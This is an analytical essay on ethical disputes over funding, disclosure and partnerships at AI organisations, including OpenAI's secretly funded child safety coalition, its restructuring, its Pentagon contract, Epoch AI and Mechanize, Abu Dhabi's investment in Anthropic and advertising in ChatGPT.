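Epoch promised that all contributors would be able to learn about industry funding and data access before they took part, and that it would publish this information without waiting to be asked. It also began contacting the mathematicians individually. OpenAI had by then commissioned a further set of even harder problems, and Epoch said the new practice would cover that work too. The original deal, under which OpenAI kept the problems and most of the solutions, did not change. Epoch did not explicitly say it would turn down a contract that let a sponsor stay secret, although it is hard to see how else it could keep its promise.

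### A child safety coalition in California

The objectors in the second dispute were member organisations of the group they criticised, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition. These organisations, mostly child safety nonprofits, had lent the coalition their names but had not done research for it.

The dispute began in October 2025, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have kept minors away from companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, if a company could foresee that they might encourage self-harm or sexual talk. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, had sponsored the bill. Its chief executive, James Steyer, then proposed putting the issue to voters in a ballot measure. OpenAI responded in December with a competing measure that, according to CalMatters, largely repeated existing law.

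On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced that they had merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have made companies estimate users' ages, submit to independent safety audits and stop aiming advertising at children. It dropped Common Sense Media's proposed ban on minors using chatbots capable of erotic talk. Common Sense Media (2026) said in its announcement that it had written the measure, but legally it was an amendment to OpenAI's own. Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)* records that a lawyer filed initiative 25-0036 on OpenAI's behalf in December, and the text that the California Attorney General published as *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* is "Amendment # 1" to that initiative.

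OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the Act. It is unclear how much of this went to the coalition, but Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily Backed...* reports that a San Francisco Standard investigation, published on 1 April 2026, found that OpenAI was the coalition's only funder. The fullest summary of the Standard's findings is Zukas (2026), *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit From*, a hostile post on the blog of a company that sells internet privacy software. According to Zukas, three OpenAI lawyers set up the coalition as a political committee on 8 January, the day before the joint announcement.

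In February the coalition's public affairs firms emailed child safety groups about the ballot measure, describing it as "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only on an attached flyer, in small print that the law required. In March the firms wrote again, asking groups to endorse "core policy principles for AI child safety", this time without naming OpenAI even in small print. The coalition went public on 17 March with 14 member organisations and a website that did not mention OpenAI on its home page or its membership page.

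Two of the 14 resigned when they learned who was paying. A third learned of it only when the Standard called. One nonprofit leader, whom the Standard did not name, described "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails "pretty misleading", but would not call them lies. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, found out in time and declined to join. He did not want OpenAI writing the rules for its own dealings with children, as Wilkins reported in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work*.

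The resignations are better evidence than anything in the FrontierMath dispute, because the two groups left when they learned who was paying and didn't have to guess what they would have done had they known. The Standard described the principles as vague but fairly uncontroversial, so the groups probably left because of the sponsor rather than the content. The quotations are weaker evidence, because nobody can check what an anonymous leader saw and Golin never belonged to the coalition.

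A suspicious recipient could have found public evidence of OpenAI's involvement within minutes. The company had announced the Act jointly with Common Sense Media and briefed reporters on it. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), which it filed with the state in January, gives the committee's full name, including the words "sponsored by OpenAI".

But the March emails asked for support for a set of principles and used a version of the name that left out the sponsor, so a reader had little reason to be suspicious. Even the television station NBC Bay Area got the relationship wrong. According to *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, the station reported that OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition, as though the coalition had come first. These groups' names were valuable to OpenAI largely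 because legislators would take them as a sign of independent support.

OpenAI did not respond when Gizmodo asked about its role. Its executives had earlier defended the Act. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, called it a possible model for other states, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). Common Sense Media also defended the Act on its merits. Steyer said that one strong measure was better than two that would confuse voters, and the organisation said the Act would be the strongest law of its kind in the country.

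Those replies fit a separate objection, from groups outside the coalition that knew who was paying. Two of them, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and Tech Oversight California, warned lawmakers that the Act defined harm too narrowly and could shield companies from liability for children's emotional distress. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reported that John Bennett of the California Initiative also disliked that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI alone. In March the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined others in asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure. A nonprofit that rejected all these criticisms and thought the Act was excellent could still resent the emails.

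Members' resignations did not cause the ballot measure to fail. By March, before the Standard's article, the campaign had already turned from the ballot to the state legislature. The California Secretary of State recorded on 21 August that the measure had fallen short of the 546,651 signatures it needed. Steyer's original proposal had failed in the same way in July. OpenAI then endorsed SB 1119, a bill with many of the same requirements, this time under its own name. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, presented the endorsement as a continuation of the company's work on the Act.

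### What disclosure cures

A sentence in an email disclosing the funder would have been enough to give the child safety groups a real choice, though its timing would have mattered. Late disclosure helps people who lend their name more than people who contribute work, because a nonprofit can withdraw its endorsement as soon as it learns who is paying, but a mathematician cannot take back a problem that OpenAI owns and has already read.

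Disclosure also has to reach the people who are deciding, and to cover what the funder gets as well as who the funder is. OpenAI's name appeared in a state filing and in the small print of a flyer, where few of the people who needed to see it did. In Epoch's case, naming the sponsor would not have been enough, because a contributor who knew that OpenAI was paying might still have assumed that Epoch would not share the answers with it.

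OpenAI has relied on much the same principle against its own critics. It sent subpoenas to Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit, and to other groups that opposed its plans to become a more conventional company. Ann O'Leary, then speaking as a lawyer for OpenAI, said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. O'Leary also signed the January filing that lists the coalition's full name. By the same reasoning, child safety groups should know when OpenAI is funding their allies.

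Contributors can only consent on their own behalf. Even if all of FrontierMath's authors had known about OpenAI's funding and agreed to it, the benchmark might still have helped speed up AI development, which affects everyone else. Similarly, well-informed nonprofits can endorse a weak law. Disclosure also wouldn't have made OpenAI's verbal promise not to train on the benchmark easier to enforce. One FrontierMath contributor doubted that even a written promise would be very reassuring, because it was unclear how anyone could check that the company had kept it.

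Disclosing the funder can add to the selection effect that critics of funders worry about. If Epoch tells every mathematician that an AI company is paying, those who most distrust AI companies will tend to decline, leaving contributors who are more comfortable with the sponsor. This hardly matters for mathematics problems, which are right or wrong whoever writes them, but it matters more for a coalition that proposes child safety rules, because the groups most likely to push for stricter rules would be the first to leave.

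## The objection that money given for safety was turned to another purpose

The mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath did not know whose money was paying them. Donors can have the opposite problem of finding out only years later what their money paid for.

People give to an organisation because of its stated purpose. If its leaders later use the money, or what it has grown into, for something else, the donors have lost the chance to support a group that would have kept to that purpose. They have a complaint even if the new use is good. Former employees who took a job because of the stated purpose sometimes make a similar complaint about their careers.

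### What the law protects

An organisation may spend a restricted gift only on the purpose the donor named, such as two years' salary for a researcher who studies AI and biological weapons. An unrestricted gift has no such limit, but a charity's leaders must still use it, like everything else the charity owns, for the purpose stated in its founding documents.

Courts have applied this rule to changes that many people would welcome. In a 1964 case, the trustees of a Californian college of osteopathy planned to teach conventional medicine instead. In a 1977 case, a hospital charity in Los Angeles wanted to lease out its hospital and spend the rent on free clinics. The courts considered whether the new use fitted the purpose for which the charity held its assets, not whether it was worthwhile. Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), in which former OpenAI employees and others opposed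 the company's restructuring, relies on both cases.

In the United States, state attorneys general are mainly responsible for enforcing a charity's purpose. Delaware's supreme court said so in 1991, and a California statute gives that state's attorney general the main responsibility. Donors generally can't sue over a completed gift unless they kept that right in writing, and employees seldom can sue. A charity's directors sometimes can, and dissenting trustees brought the osteopathy case. A former employee who thinks a charity has abandoned its purpose can therefore do little except offer evidence in someone else's lawsuit or try to persuade an official. Former OpenAI employees did both in April 2025.

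### What OpenAI told its staff

OpenAI's nonprofit has controlled its for-profit arm since creating it in 2019. In December 2024 the board announced a plan to turn the arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The new company would run the business, and the nonprofit would own shares in it and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science (OpenAI, 2024).

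Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early donor, was already suing it for abandoning its mission. On 11 April 2025, twelve former employees asked the court for permission to file an amicus brief, which offers the judge information or argument from people outside the case. They had worked at OpenAI between 2018 and 2024, some as research or policy leads. According to NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case*, they argued that the nonprofit would "fundamentally violate its mission" if it gave up control.

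They argued in part that executives had repeatedly stressed that nonprofit control was important to the mission, and that many people joined because of it, according to The Star's *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025). The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* adds that some had turned down offers from Google or Anthropic. The brief also described a staff meeting in late 2020 at which chief executive Sam Altman called the nonprofit's oversight critical to putting safety and broad benefit ahead of short-term profit, according to Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025).

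Legally, a career is not a charitable gift, so none of this gave the former employees a claim of their own. But it is good evidence of what OpenAI's leaders said the structure was for, and it matches their public statements. When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it announced that every investor and employee signed an agreement putting the company's charter first, even at the cost of their financial stake.

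In its charter, OpenAI makes an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it does. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The former employees argued that nobody could rely on this promise once shareholders were in charge, because shareholders would want the company to race ahead and perhaps cut corners on safety. That seems right, since an ordinary investor would be very unlikely to choose to help a competitor win.

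Todor Markov, one of the twelve and by then a researcher at Anthropic, made a harsher accusation. He said in a declaration that OpenAI had used the charter as "a smoke screen" to attract idealistic staff, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). His reasoning was partly that he believed Altman had lied about making departing employees sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements, and so had probably lied about the charter too. This is a weak inference, since Altman could have misled people about exit contracts and still have meant what he said about the nonprofit in 2020. OpenAI's leaders may have changed their minds when they saw how much money they needed.

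Markov told Goldman that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won, because much of his savings was in OpenAI shares. He also said that his involvement had nothing to do with Musk. However, his job at a competitor is a reason to treat his claims with some caution. OpenAI didn't comment directly on his allegations, but said in a statement that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere", and that the new structure was the one Anthropic used, "where some of these former employees now work".

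The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to accept the brief. She wrote in her order, reproduced in the forum post *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, that the brief "contains factual assertions" and would not help with the legal issues then before her. She was ruling on motions to dismiss. At that stage a judge normally assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and asks only whether they would support a claim, so the former employees' knowledge of the facts was of no use to her yet.

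### The letter to the attorneys general

The open letter went to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could act on it. Ten former OpenAI employees signed, along with law professors, three Nobel laureates and several nonprofits. Five of the ten had also signed the brief, so 17 former employees signed at least one of the two documents. Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser, said the reason was worry about "who owns and controls this technology once it's created", according to MarketBeat. Nisan Stiennon, who had left in 2020, told reporters that OpenAI "may one day build technology that could get us all killed", NBC DFW reported.

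They began with OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which give its purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". On this reading, building AGI has never been OpenAI's purpose, only one way of serving it, and the nonprofit must stop building AGI if doing so no longer serves that purpose. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said almost exactly this in 2019. In December 2024, a deputy to California's attorney general had already cited clauses in the articles under which OpenAI's assets are "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose", according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*.

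Not for Private Gain then compared six safeguards before and after the proposed change:

| Safeguard | Structure in April 2025 | Proposed structure |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Yes | No |
| Leaders owe that purpose a duty which attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit gets the rest | Yes | Reportedly no |
| Most board members are independent | Yes | Unknown |
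| AGI would belong to the nonprofit | Yes | Not by default |
| OpenAI would stop competing and assist a safer project | Yes | Unknown |

The last four rows are partly guesses, because OpenAI had not said what it would do. The first two rows follow from the plan and matter more. Directors of the nonprofit may ignore profit if the mission requires it, and an elected attorney general can sue them if they neglect the mission. Directors of a public benefit corporation have to consider shareholders' returns, and only shareholders can sue over how they balance those returns against the mission. In a later letter, Not for Private Gain pointed out that the existing duty also depended on the nonprofit having full management control of the for-profit arm. Without that control, an attorney general could still give orders to the nonprofit's board, but the board might not be able to carry them out.

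OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would receive shares at a fair valuation. The signatories answered that no price could be high enough, because no amount of money would buy the nonprofit as much influence over AGI as it already had. They compared the plan to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

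The signatories blamed investors for much of the pressure on OpenAI to restructure. OpenAI said in a court filing that investors in its recent rounds had insisted on terms that freed them from some funding commitments, or let them take their money back with interest, if it failed to simplify its capital structure. OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to receive the whole of a $40 billion round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*. The signatories argued that OpenAI had built its structure to withstand this kind of pressure and was now citing the pressure as a reason to dismantle it.

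### OpenAI's need for capital

In OpenAI's reply, its founders admit that they were wrong in 2015 to think progress would depend mainly on good ideas from good researchers. They paid for the work with donations then, but by 2019 they estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. By the end of 2024 the big companies were investing hundreds of billions, and investors on that scale wanted ordinary shares. A nonprofit can't do much for humanity if nobody will finance the company it controls, and OpenAI argued that the plan would multiply donors' gifts "manyfold" and create one of the best-funded nonprofits in history.

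OpenAI's lawyers repeated the point to California's attorney general in a May 2025 letter obtained by Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism. They said that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the structure. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* treats this as contradicting an earlier report that a funding round was oversubscribed, but both can be true, because a round can attract more money than it needs even after some investors decline.

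OpenAI's need for capital is hard to dispute, since the SoftBank round alone was almost 300 times the $137 million in cash that OpenAI had raised in donations. But that need does more to justify lifting the cap on profits than ending nonprofit control, and the signatories complained that OpenAI had never explained how the two were connected. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan to end nonprofit control, and SoftBank's finance chief said that "nothing has really changed". Either investors had never needed nonprofit control to end, or the control that remained was too weak to concern them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025) records that the state's attorney general did not object to the revised plan that October.

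The former employees' case also has a weakness. Their letter lists promises that OpenAI had broken, such as one to give a fifth of its computing power to the team working on AGI safety, and they also wrote that OpenAI rushed safety tests to meet a release date. All of this happened under nonprofit control, and the nonprofit board tried to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and failed. The signatories replied to this difficulty in a note, arguing that when an organisation breaks an enforceable commitment, the answer is to enforce it. That's a fair reply, but it means the structure's value depended on how far the attorneys general were willing to enforce it. Given how badly nonprofit control had worked, the claim that no price could compensate for losing it looks too strong.

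### Epoch AI and Mechanize

The OpenAI dispute was about a charity's purpose and what the charity could do with its own assets. It is less clear whether a donor's purpose also binds people after they leave the organisation the donor funded. In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left their jobs at Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated workplaces where AI models can practise doing jobs. Its stated aim is to make the full automation of the economy possible. Epoch publicly wished them luck.

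In this case, the targets of criticism were the people who had left Epoch to found Mechanize. The critics were members of online forums for effective altruism and AI safety, some of whom argued on donors' behalf, and no former Epoch employee seems to have joined them. Open Philanthropy and others had paid Epoch to study trends in AI, and the critics assumed that the money was meant to make AI safer. They objected that people who had built up their knowledge and reputations at Epoch would now use them to speed AI up. One critic called this a betrayal of funders who wanted to slow AI down, then corrected the claim to say that the funders had wanted to understand AI trends better. The correction helps Mechanize's founders, because Epoch's funders did get that understanding.

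One campaigner had called Barnett a "sellout and traitor", and he answered on the effective altruism forum. He said that Mechanize had no philanthropic money and no financial overlap with Epoch, and that it did not plan to make meaningful use of benchmarks, data or tools from the founders' earlier jobs. As far as he knew, the grant that had supported him never mentioned slowing AI down. He thought it absurd to expect an employee to follow indefinitely the views of whoever had once funded their employer.

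He was right about that, but some critics had a more modest duty in mind. One compared the founders to a lawyer who spends several years learning the trade at an environmental charity and then goes straight to a timber company for much more money. Governments often restrict what officials may do for a while after leaving, partly because even appearing to cash in does harm. The same critic was inclined to think the facts cleared Barnett. Another noticed that Barnett's word "meaningful" was open to interpretation. But nobody produced evidence that Mechanize had taken anything that belonged to Epoch, and people can't leave their expertise behind when they change jobs. Much of Epoch's research was public, so AI companies could already use it.

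A better argument against the founders is that if people who doubt that AI is dangerous leave a forecasting group to profit from speeding AI up, funders will trust such people less and start to insist on staff who share their fears. The group's forecasts will then get worse, because doubters can catch mistakes that worried colleagues would miss. Other forum members replied that the founders had never hidden their scepticism, and that a funder who cared could have asked about it. One defender disclosed an investment in Mechanize.

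Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, stayed, and said he would continue to serve its "public benefit mission". He wrote that he had helped to start Epoch to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He said he had tried to be open about this, but changed his mind often and couldn't report every change. He added that his colleagues' views differed from his, and that he thought this variety made Epoch better at working out what would happen. He also said that he personally supported faster AI development so that people close to him could benefit, but denied that this made his reasons for working at Epoch selfish.

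Those remarks, unlike Barnett's departure, raised a question about Epoch's earlier donations. In February 2023 Epoch had been raising money to last until September 2025, so it could still have been spending gifts from people who donated when its leaders were more worried about AI. One forum member asked whether Epoch should offer to return the unspent part or pass it on to another group. They compared Epoch to a progressive campaign that moves to the centre, which they said shouldn't use progressives' money to promote its new position. The same member conceded that any shift at Epoch was milder, and that donors had arguably received the forecasts they paid for. Another asked whether, by the same reasoning, 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, should refund its donors because it had decided to concentrate on AI. Nobody in the discussion established what Epoch had told its donors or how much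 of their money was left.

### What a donor is owed after a change of mind

Suppose someone makes an unrestricted gift of $1 million to a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. The nonprofit tells donors on its fundraising page that good forecasts will help the world avoid a catastrophe. The gift brings its bank balance to $4 million. A year later it has spent $1.6 million, and its leaders have come to believe that the danger is small and that AI should arrive sooner. Since 60% of the money is left, it seems fair to count $600,000 as the donor's remaining share.

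The nonprofit owes nothing for the $400,000 it has spent, because that money paid for what the donor meant to fund. What it owes for the rest depends on what the leaders do next. If they keep publishing the same kind of forecasts by the same methods, the donor is still getting the promised work. Changing their views does not in itself divert any money, but the leaders should tell the donor promptly about the change so that the donor can decide whether to give again.

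Suppose they use the money to make training data for AI companies. If the nonprofit's purpose in its founding documents is research on AI for the public benefit, an attorney general might struggle to bring a case. If its purpose there is to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, there could well be a case, even though the gift was unrestricted. If the donor had restricted the gift to forecasting, the $600,000 would have to be spent on forecasting, whatever purpose the founding documents gave.

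Broad wording in the founding documents would not settle what the leaders owe morally, because the donor relied on the fundraising page. The leaders should offer to give up any remaining money they have not already committed. If $250,000 of it has to cover salaries and rent under existing contracts, that leaves $350,000. Sending this to another charity that the donor approves of would usually be better than returning it, because the donor may already have claimed a tax deduction and a charity's leaders can't freely give its assets to a private person.

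The public evidence suggests that Epoch kept forecasting, while OpenAI comes closer to having changed its work. A refund would not have helped in OpenAI's case, because it had spent its donors' money long before 2024. That money had helped create the nonprofit's control of a company that investors valued at $300 billion, so the former employees asked the attorneys general to protect that control, not to recover donations.

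A strict duty to offer refunds would also give leaders a reason not to change their minds, or at least not to mention it, if they knew a change of mind would lose them $350,000. People first asked about Epoch's unspent money because of Sevilla's openness. Donors could protect themselves by giving for one year at a time, but an organisation would then have to please its funders every year, which would give them more power over what it says.

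## The objection that some partners and revenue should be refused

Some critics think it is wrong for an organisation to accept certain customers, investors and ways of earning, however useful the money would be. They would object even if the organisation resisted its funders' influence, told every contributor who was paying and spent each gift as the donor intended. The objection mostly concerns AI companies, which have products to sell and need far more capital than any nonprofit.

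### The argument from complicity

A locksmith who cuts keys for a known burglar has done something wrong, even though the burglar does the stealing, and even if the locksmith gives the fee to charity. Critics apply the same reasoning to AI safety organisations:

1. A partner is doing something seriously wrong, or probably will.
2. The organisation's product or cooperation helps the partner to do it, and its leaders know this.
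3. Knowingly helping with a serious wrong is itself wrong, even if the organisation does good with what it earns.
4. So the organisation should refuse the partner.

The usual reply is that refusing changes nothing, because someone else will take the business. In 2018 Google declined to renew its work for Project Maven, in which the US military used AI to analyse drone footage, partly because Google's employees objected. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the work. Google was still right to stop, according to the argument from complicity, because another company's willingness to do the work doesn't excuse doing it. Someone who cares only about outcomes will see little point in stopping. Many people probably hold a view in between, that complicity counts heavily against a deal but a large enough benefit can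 outweigh it. It also matters how direct the help is. Selling a government the software it uses to spy on its critics seems worse than letting its investment fund profit from some shares.

Critics may object to what a partner will do with the product, to who gains from an investment, or to what a business model rewards. The objection to a business model is closer to the worry that funders influence an organisation's judgement, except that the money would distort a product instead of a research finding. It isn't strictly about complicity, because the organisation itself would be tempted to cause the harm.

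The remedy depends on what the critic objects to. If the partner is unacceptable, the organisation has to refuse it. If the terms are the problem, a better contract might be enough. If the leaders decided too fast, or without asking the right people, a slower decision could have met the complaint even if the partner and terms had stayed the same.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

Anthropic won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025 and became the only AI company cleared to work on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026). Early in 2026 the two sides disagreed over new terms. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on permission to use the models for "all lawful purposes". The talks collapsed at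 the end of February. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. A federal court ruled in August that this declaration was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Within hours of the talks collapsing, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the classified networks.

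Caitlin Kalinowski, who had worked on robotics hardware at OpenAI since November 2024, announced her resignation on 7 March. She wrote that AI had an important role in national security, but that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got" (Michigan Public, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*, 2026). In a later post, she wrote that OpenAI had rushed out its announcement of the Pentagon deal "without the guardrails defined", and called this "a governance concern first and foremost" (Outlook Business, *OpenAI Robotics Chief Caitlin Kalinowski Resigns Over "Rushed" Pentagon Defense Deal*).

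By her own account, Kalinowski's main complaint was about how OpenAI had made the decision. She also cared about the terms, but she did not object to the Pentagon as a customer. Sam Altman largely conceded her main complaint when he called the deal "definitely rushed".

OpenAI published part of the contract, and its wording bears on whether more time would have helped. In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company names three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The published terms are more complicated:

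- The Pentagon may use the models for "all lawful purposes".
- The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.
- The original text prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from commercial sources.
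- The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.
- The models run only in the cloud, behind OpenAI's own safety systems, and OpenAI staff with security clearance monitor how they work.

The clause on weapons is narrower than the red line, because it applies only where the law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says later changes to laws and policies wouldn't loosen the contract, because it refers to them as they stand today. The published text gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but the clause about human control has no date, and a lawyer could presumably argue over it.

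OpenAI also argues that a cloud-only contract rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would have to carry the model on board. This restriction seems a good safeguard against a drone that flies and fires on its own without a connection, but a weaker one against a system that picks targets on a server and sends them to a weapon.

The surveillance clause is the best evidence for Kalinowski's complaint. OpenAI said the March wording made its principles clearer, but the new text covers purchased data, which the original didn't mention. If a few more days could produce tighter wording, OpenAI could have waited for it before announcing the deal. Kalinowski resigned after the change, which makes sense if she mainly objected to the rushed process, because better terms wouldn't have changed that.

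OpenAI replied that the agreement "creates a workable path for responsible national security uses of AI" and repeated two of its red lines. This addresses the objection that the deal is bad, but not the objection that OpenAI made it too quickly. OpenAI had already published a better answer to the charge of haste. It had stayed out of classified work until it thought its safeguards were ready, and it wanted to calm a dispute that was damaging relations between the government and the whole industry. It had also asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. Those are reasons to move fast, though they don't explain why the surveillance wording had to come afterwards.

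OpenAI also disputed press descriptions of Kalinowski's job. According to the company's statement in The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026), she handled hardware and operations within the robotics division and did not lead all of robotics. This matters a little, because someone in that job may well have had no part in the contract talks. But her complaint didn't depend on secret knowledge, since the order of events was public and Altman agreed that the company had hurried.

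In an open letter that Nolan describes, nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees urged their leaders to refuse government requests to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous lethal targeting. Like Anthropic, they objected to particular uses, not to all military work. OpenAI can say that its contract meets their demand on surveillance, at least since 2 March. On weapons, the contract meets it only as far as law and Pentagon policy do, or as far as the cloud-only rule works.

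### Abu Dhabi's stake in Anthropic

MGX is an investment firm launched in 2024 by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI company G42. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Anthropic at first ruled out money from the Gulf on moral and national security grounds, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). But in February 2026 it announced a $30 billion funding round that MGX and six other firms had led or co-led, and in which Qatar's state fund had also invested (Anthropic, 2026). MGX also joined a $65 billion round in May and bought more shares when Anthropic went public in November.

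A spokesperson for MGX put its paper gain on Anthropic at about $20 billion at the end of the first day's trading, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026). Anthropic was then worth about $1.76 trillion, so MGX must have owned at least 1.1% of it. The share price has since fallen, which has reduced the gain.

The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* argues against this investment. In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI, and also took more money from a firm controlled by Abu Dhabi's royal family. The Emirates ban political parties and imprison dissidents, and researchers have linked Sheikh Tahnoon to the hacking of activists' phones. Matthew Tokson, a law professor, told The Intercept that the investment made Anthropic's stand against authoritarianism look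 like "a cynical policy position". Anthropic declined to comment.

The Intercept and Tokson are outsiders. No former Anthropic employee appears to have objected to the Gulf money on the record, though some have criticised the company over other things. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit in September 2026, criticised the company over safety. Former employees' silence about MGX is hard to interpret. They may agree with the decision, or may object but think the danger from AI itself matters much more. Many also own shares whose value partly depends on investors' enthusiasm.

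In a message to staff that leaked in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why the company would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would enrich dictators and said he was "not thrilled about it", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

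Amodei's main reason for considering Gulf investment was competition. The Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest, and *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) quotes him as saying that without it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". He would have preferred the whole industry to hold back, but since it hadn't, he thought a company that refused alone would fall behind rivals with fewer scruples. He promised to keep any investment "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", so that the investors gained no leverage. He also doubted whether this would fully work, because investors who might join a future round have "some soft power" even if nobody mentions it.

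Amodei's limits on the terms would help with a different objection from The Intercept's. A purely financial investment restricts what Abu Dhabi can do to Anthropic but not what Abu Dhabi gains, and the $20 billion is the kind of gain that critics of the investment have in mind. Someone who objects to MGX as a partner will be satisfied only if Anthropic refuses its money.

Amodei's position on leverage has held up fairly well so far. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus, the founders hold a special class of share that should let them largely run the company indefinitely. The Intercept also thinks MGX's influence is probably limited, but it found internet records suggesting that staff at MGX and G42 can use Anthropic's models. If they do, Abu Dhabi is a customer as well as an investor, and critics can ask what it does with the product.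 That question is more serious for G42 than for most customers because a Citizen Lab researcher has tied the company to ToTok, a messaging app that the Emirati government reportedly used to spy on people.

It is less clear that Anthropic needed the money. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. The February and May rounds together raised $95 billion from dozens of investors, and Anthropic did not say how much came from MGX. So far, then, it could have done without MGX's contribution. But it had promised to buy about $800 billion of computing power, roughly six times what it had left. Amodei also couldn't have known in 2025 how eager other investors would be.

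Refusing would not have kept Abu Dhabi out of the industry. MGX also owns shares in OpenAI and xAI, and since November it has been able to buy Anthropic's shares on the open market. If the objection is complicity, this does not excuse Anthropic's decisions in earlier rounds, when it could still choose its investors, but it does limit what a refusal could achieve now.

Another, milder complaint about how Anthropic handled the decision is that the public learned of the change, and of Amodei's own doubts, from a leak. Amodei had explained the decision to employees well before the 2026 rounds, so they had longer to argue about it than OpenAI's staff seem to have had over the Pentagon. Anthropic could have met the complaint by publishing the reasons and the limits itself, and it could still publish the limits.

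### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked there for two years on how to build and price AI models and on early safety policies, resigned on the Monday of the week testing began, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). Two days later she explained why in a New York Times essay, which DT Next also published as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*.

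Hitzig accepts that AI is expensive to run and doesn't think advertising is immoral, but she worries about advertising in ChatGPT because of what people have told it. They have confided their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts, partly because they believed the chatbot had no hidden agenda. A company that sells advertising can earn more by using such material to hold people's attention and work out what will persuade them. OpenAI has promised to label the advertisements, put them at the bottom of answers and keep them from influencing what ChatGPT tells people. Hitzig expects the first version of the advertisements to follow these rules, but thinks later versions will break them because OpenAI is building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules".

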